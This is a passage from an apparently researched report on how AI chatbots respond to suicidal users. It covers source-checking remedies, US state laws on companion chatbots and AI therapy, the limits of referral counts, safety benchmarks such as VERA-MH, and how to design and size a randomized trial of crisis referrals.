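The most promising remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to have software compare each claim with its source before the user sees the answer. SourceCheckup is good evidence that this can work. Doctors reviewed 110 statements that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported and agreed about 105 of them, even though the model dated from early 2024. The checker can still make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer, as a second AI model often does. It will also wrongly flag some sound answers.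 If it flags 10% of the 700 sound ones, that adds 70 false alarms to the 240 unsound answers it catches, which is tolerable if a flag only leads to another search. A claim that matches its source can also be wrong because the source is wrong.

The chatbot can delete a sentence or mark it as unsourced when the software finds no support for it. Amani and colleagues' accuracy scores suggest that such a mark would be a useful warning. People also seem to respond to such warnings, since 29 participants in the Theta experiment wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources.

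Another remedy is to quote the supporting passage beside the claim, so that the user doesn't have to open the page and search for it. In the Theta experiment, people spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source, compared with 1.1 when they didn't. A quotation would save most of that extra time, and software can easily confirm that the words appear on the page. But the evidence for this remedy is indirect, and the trivia players in the previous section trusted explanations with quotations more, whether or not the answer was right. A quotation can also mislead by stopping just before an exception, so the app should show the sentences around it.

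Fewer links would take less work to check, but the evidence for showing fewer is mixed. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, one citation raised trust as much as five, but people who saw five were more likely to check. A short answer with one well-chosen link per important claim is probably better than a list of 15 links at the end.

Most chatbots should give an explanation along with the answer and its sources. In the Theta experiment, giving only the answer and sources worked best when the AI was wrong. But by the figures in the table of results, people do better when they also get an explanation once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, and current models are right far more often than that on simple factual questions.

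It may be better to keep the explanation and highlight any contradictions in it. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with population figures that put the share at about half. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it didn't. With so few questions, other differences between the questions could explain the gap. But software could look for the same kind of conflict between an answer and its source, and show the user the two figures side by side.

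## Legal duties and tests of whether a design works

Referring suicidal users to a crisis line is becoming a legal duty in the United States, while companies mostly decide for themselves whether a chatbot links to sources or consults a second model. By September 2026, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which can keep up a humanlike relationship with a user. All 12 require operators to detect suicidal users and refer them to help (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

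### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available in the state, these duties:

1. The operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Without one, the chatbot may not talk to users at all.
2. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the operator must show a notification that refers them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line.
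3. It must publish details of the protocol on its website.
4. From 1 July 2027, it must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these notifications it issued in the previous calendar year. The office will post the data online.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. A chatbot doesn't have to be designed for companionship to be covered, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. That exemption probably doesn't apply to ChatGPT, because many people also use it for personal conversations.

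New York's older, narrower law has been in force since 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Its text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), covers systems designed to simulate a human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so it probably doesn't cover a general assistant that mostly responds to questions.

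Operators of the AI companions the law covers must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go into a suicide prevention fund.

Sophie Rottenberg was living in New York when she died, nine months before the law took effect. The law would probably have made no difference to her even if it had been in force and covered ChatGPT, because ChatGPT had already suggested 988.

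### Laws passed in 2026

The newer laws differ most in which chatbots they cover and what operators have to disclose. The table draws on the legal texts and *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026). Colorado's date comes from *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts* (Fox and Shah, 2026), and its reporting duty comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*.

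| State | In force | Are general assistants covered? | What the operator must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Probably not | Nothing |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Probably some | Yearly number of referrals, to the state, from July 2027 |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | Probably not | Yearly number of referrals, on a public website |
| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Probably some | Yearly number of referrals, on its website and in its app |
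| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | Yes, with exceptions such as business tools | Yearly report on its protocol, to the attorney general |

Laws in Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, like Colorado's, cover any bot that simulates human conversation. Nebraska's takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

Oregon has come closest to regulating what happens after a user turns down a referral. Its *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to use clinical best practices to decide how the chatbot provides "additional intervention" if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. An earlier draft would have required the chatbot to repeat the referral until the user stopped expressing them. Gemini 3.7 Flash did roughly that in the audit by Nepal and colleagues, and rarely offered to keep talking.

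Dropping that requirement was a good decision, because the final wording allows the chatbot to ask what puts the user off. But the law doesn't define "additional intervention", and Gluck points out that operators can't tell whether they have to do more than provide resources.

California added stronger rules for children in a second law, Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported the law, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

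Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to connect to 988 or a similar line, or do both. It must tell the child about any notice to the parent, and it may not choose to notify the parent if that risks serious harm to the child. This exception removes much of the risk of alerting a violent parent, provided that the operator knows about the violence.

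However, an operator that knows a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations must notify a parent if practicable. That provision omits the exception for dangerous parents and should include it.

New York has also passed a law on minors, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, the law bans 12 categories of unsafe features, including chatbots that encourage self-harm.

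### Therapy by AI

Illinois regulates AI therapy more strictly than most states regulate AI companions. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), published on an app maker's website, summarises the Illinois law, which has been in force since 1 August 2025. Nobody may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may not let the AI make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions or mental states. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. Rhode Island copied most of this in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month.

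A clinician's review therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a therapy chatbot legal in Illinois. In the Therabot trial, staff read the chatbot's messages after it had sent them, but the chatbot still conducted the therapy. The ban on detecting mental states could also create legal problems for a clinician who wants software to flag suicidal clients, which is one of the more useful things software can do. A better rule would let AI detect danger as long as a person decides how to respond.

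These laws don't stop people from using a general chatbot as a therapist, as Rottenberg did. They mainly restrict what companies and clinicians offer.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some health software as medical devices. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, including when these devices should pass a patient to a human. The committee only advises the agency, so its discussion created no legal duty to do this.

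### Why the number of referrals doesn't measure benefit

A referral count measures only how often a chatbot offered help, and a worse design can easily have a higher count. Even so, in *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*, the non-profit Lines for Life expects the new data to let Oregon "measure the real-world impact of these safeguards over time".

If two of the detectors described earlier each checked 800 million users once, the one with the accuracy of Koko's 2017 classifiers would trigger about 16.7 million referrals, nearly all of them false alarms. The judge from the Ash audit would trigger about 7.9 million. If 10% of the referred people who were in real danger then contacted a crisis line, the first detector would lead to about 77,000 contacts and the second to about 120,000. The company with the worse detector would therefore report more than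 twice as many referrals while getting help to fewer people.

Repetition also inflates the count, because California requires operators to report how many times they issued a notification, not how many people received one. If a chatbot repeats a crisis line's number after each of ten refusals, its operator could report 11 referrals for one person who never called. A lower count could mean that users are less distressed or that they have learned to hide their distress.

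Even comparing one year with the next may be difficult at first. Mondaq notes that it is unclear whether Washington operators must count referrals from before the law took effect.

An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have produced somewhat better data. According to the California State Assembly, it required operators to report how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and to undergo regular outside audits. The final text dropped both requirements. With those reports, the state could have estimated what share of these users received a referral, though not whether they used it.

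Each step from a chatbot's reply to a benefit for the user needs its own measure:

| Level | What to measure | Who measures it now |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | Whether the chatbot recognises danger and responds safely | Most published tests |
| Offer | How many people receive a referral | Operators, under the new state laws, though they count referrals instead of people |
| Contact | What share of those people reach a crisis line | Koko's trial, from users' own reports |
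| Treatment | What share attend an appointment or get other continuing care | Nobody, for crisis referrals from general chatbots |
| Harm avoided | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm and deaths in the following months | Nobody, for crisis referrals from general chatbots |

The lower levels matter more but are harder to measure. States could make their reports much more useful by also asking for the number of different people referred and the share who tapped the link, neither of which would require anyone's name.

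### What the existing tests measure

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Most of the team work for Spring Health, the company whose clinicians phone people after a screening. A language model plays 100 different users, 90 at some risk of suicide and ten at no risk. A second model reads each conversation and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The answers determine five ratings, on whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and was clear about the limits of AI.

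The test covers only the text of the chatbot's replies, not pop-ups or human escalation outside the conversation, so Claude.ai's helpline banner and OpenAI's Trusted Contact can't affect the score. Belli and colleagues state that they test safety, not effectiveness.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked an earlier version against human judgment in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Six Spring Health clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with three chatbots, with three clinicians rating each one. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81.

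This is good evidence that the software can replace clinicians in applying the scoring guide, but it doesn't show whether replies with high scores lead more people to get help, because no real users took part. The clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. The scoring guide also treats addressing a user's barriers to seeking help as best practice, although in the Dutch trial tailored answers to those barriers didn't increase use of the helpline. Bentley and colleagues warn against using the test as a comprehensive certification.

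Other research has also concentrated on chatbots' replies. Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, reviewed studies from January 2020 to December 2025 and found 29 papers, 20 of which only audited chatbots' responses. The chatbots were generally empathetic but often missed indirect signs of risk and took several turns to refer the user to help.

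That last finding is already dated, because the chatbots in the audit by Nepal and colleagues nearly always gave a referral in their first reply. Audits go out of date with every new model, but a finding about what makes people willing to call may last for years. Kelly and colleagues call for studies that follow people in real-world or clinical settings and measure the short- and long-term effects of chatbots' responses.

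VERA-MH and DistressBench are still worth running before a release, because they can catch a dangerous reply before any user sees it. A trial with real people would begin after a chatbot had passed both tests.

### How to run a trial

The trial should compare different ways of making a referral and give everyone at least the current one. Suppose a company wants to know whether a button that connects the user directly to a counsellor works better than a phone number. It could proceed as follows:

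1. Leave out anyone in immediate danger, as in the handoff trial suggested earlier.
2. Assign everyone else at random to the phone number or the button, and keep each person in the same group if they come back.
3. Record how many people in each group reach the crisis line.
4. Contact those who agreed to it after a day, a week and a month. Ask whether they reached anyone, whether they are getting care and whether they still have suicidal thoughts.
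5. Compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who ignored the offer.

Koko's trial and the Dutch one are useful models for random assignment, but neither confirmed that people had reached a counsellor. A trial can confirm this by asking participants to let the crisis line tell researchers whether they made contact. Alternatively, the crisis line can set up a separate number or web link for each group and report only each group's total, so that the company never learns who called.

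Totals protect privacy well and include people who would ignore a survey. But they can count a person more than once, if someone calls three times for example, and they miss anyone who remembers the number 988 and dials it directly. The line could reduce repeat counting by tracking callers instead of calls. Direct dialing would distort the comparison if one design made it more likely, so the follow-up survey should ask about it.

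The trial should also look for harm. If more people leave the conversation after one kind of referral, the referral may have driven them away, or they may have left to call the crisis line. The company can tell these apart by comparing departures with the crisis line's contact totals. A design that causes more departures without more contacts is probably harmful.

Hidden distress is harder to detect because the chatbot's records contain only what users chose to reveal. In the trial, researchers could give a sample of users from each group a confidential questionnaire whose answers the company can't read. If both groups report suicidal thoughts equally often in the questionnaire but one mentions them less to the chatbot, users in that group are probably hiding them. The researchers should also ask about unwanted police visits and long waits at the crisis line.

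### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates in the two groups, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor of 7.85 is for 80% power and the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a rise in uptake from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 people per group (7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0004).

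| Effect to detect | Rate in the control group | Rate with the new design | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake doubles | 10% | 20% | 200 |
| Uptake rises by half | 10% | 15% | 680 |
| Uptake rises by a fifth | 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| Uptake rises by a fifth from a low level | 1% | 1.2% | 43,000 |
| Yearly deaths fall by a fifth | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 in 1,000 | 350,000 |

The death rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. A higher-risk group would need fewer participants, but recruiting one would be harder.

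A large chatbot company could easily run the trial of 3,800 people per group. By the earlier estimate, about 180,000 Americans a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT. If 5% of them agreed to take part, OpenAI could recruit both groups in under a week. The 988 crisis line would receive about 380 contacts from one group and 460 from the other, a tiny addition to the roughly 170,000 it already handles each week.

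If the trial relied on a survey that only 41% of people answered, as in Koko's trial, it would need to enrol about 9,300 people per group. Even then, the results would be biased if the people who answered differed from those who didn't, which is another reason to get totals from the crisis line.

The figure of 350,000 for deaths is much too low for a trial of this kind. If a new button raises uptake from 10% to 12%, only two more people in 100 contact the line. Even if this prevented every death among them, the overall death rate would fall by only about 2%, assuming they were at average risk. Detecting a fall that small would take more than 30 million people per group.

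Suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicides, but a trial that measured them would still have to be very large. People whom Spring Health's clinicians reached were 5.6 percentage points less likely to report suicidal thoughts again. If contacting a crisis line had an equally large effect, a two-point rise in uptake would lower the share of the whole group reporting suicidal thoughts again by about 0.1 points. A trial would need about two million people per group to detect that.

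Researchers who compare referrals should therefore measure mainly whether people make contact, and study separately whether contact helps. If a trial changed the wording of a referral and found no difference in deaths, researchers would learn almost nothing about whether the new wording works. Larger changes, such as having a counsellor join the chat, might affect enough people for a trial to detect a reduction in suicidal thoughts.

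### Who could run it, and whether a control group is fair

No single organisation has everything the trial needs. AI companies can assign users at random, and crisis lines know who made contact. Universities have ethics committees and less reason to want a particular result. ThroughLine, which already connects several AI companies with helplines, could supply the separate links. Before the trial starts, the AI company should commit to publishing the result, because otherwise it could quietly drop a trial that made its product look bad.

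Adam's Law gives companies a reason to start, because independent auditors will have to document the tests an operator used to check whether its protections for children work. The first audits are due by 1 January 2029 for chatbots already on the market, although companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The law doesn't specify which tests count, so an operator might submit scores from simulated conversations. The attorney general should make clear that such scores can't show whether children reach help. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit.

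The objection that no one in a crisis should be part of an experiment is decisive against a control group that receives no referral, which would also break the law in several states. The objection is much weaker when everyone gets the current standard of help and nobody knows whether the new version is better. Companies already change how their chatbots respond to suicidal users. Giving a new version to everyone at once exposes more people to a possible mistake than a trial does, and makes the mistake harder to detect.

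If there are enough counsellors for only half of the users, some users have to go without a direct connection to one, even though it might seem so obviously better that withholding it would be wrong. Choosing at random who gets a connection is at least as fair as serving whoever arrives at a quiet time, and the result of the comparison could justify paying for more counsellors.

Consent is a harder problem, because a long consent form is an obstacle for someone in distress. The company could ask users to take part in safety research when they sign up, and let them withdraw at any time. An ethics committee might allow a comparison of two ordinary referrals without individual consent if the researchers received only totals. Follow-up surveys and any link to medical or death records should always require consent. An independent board should monitor the results and stop the trial if one version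 is clearly doing harm.

### What companies have published

The largest AI companies have published a good deal about what their chatbots do but very little about what happens to users afterwards. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many people click on a helpline or how many reach one.

Koko and Spring Health, both much smaller, have published more about outcomes. Their studies have weaknesses, but outsiders can see and criticise them.

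Partnership on AI says the challenges companies face include evaluating "outcomes that actually matter" and legal mandates that may lack evidence. Although deaths are difficult to measure, companies can easily count taps on a helpline button. OpenAI could include that number in its first safety report, along with the number of different people who saw the button.
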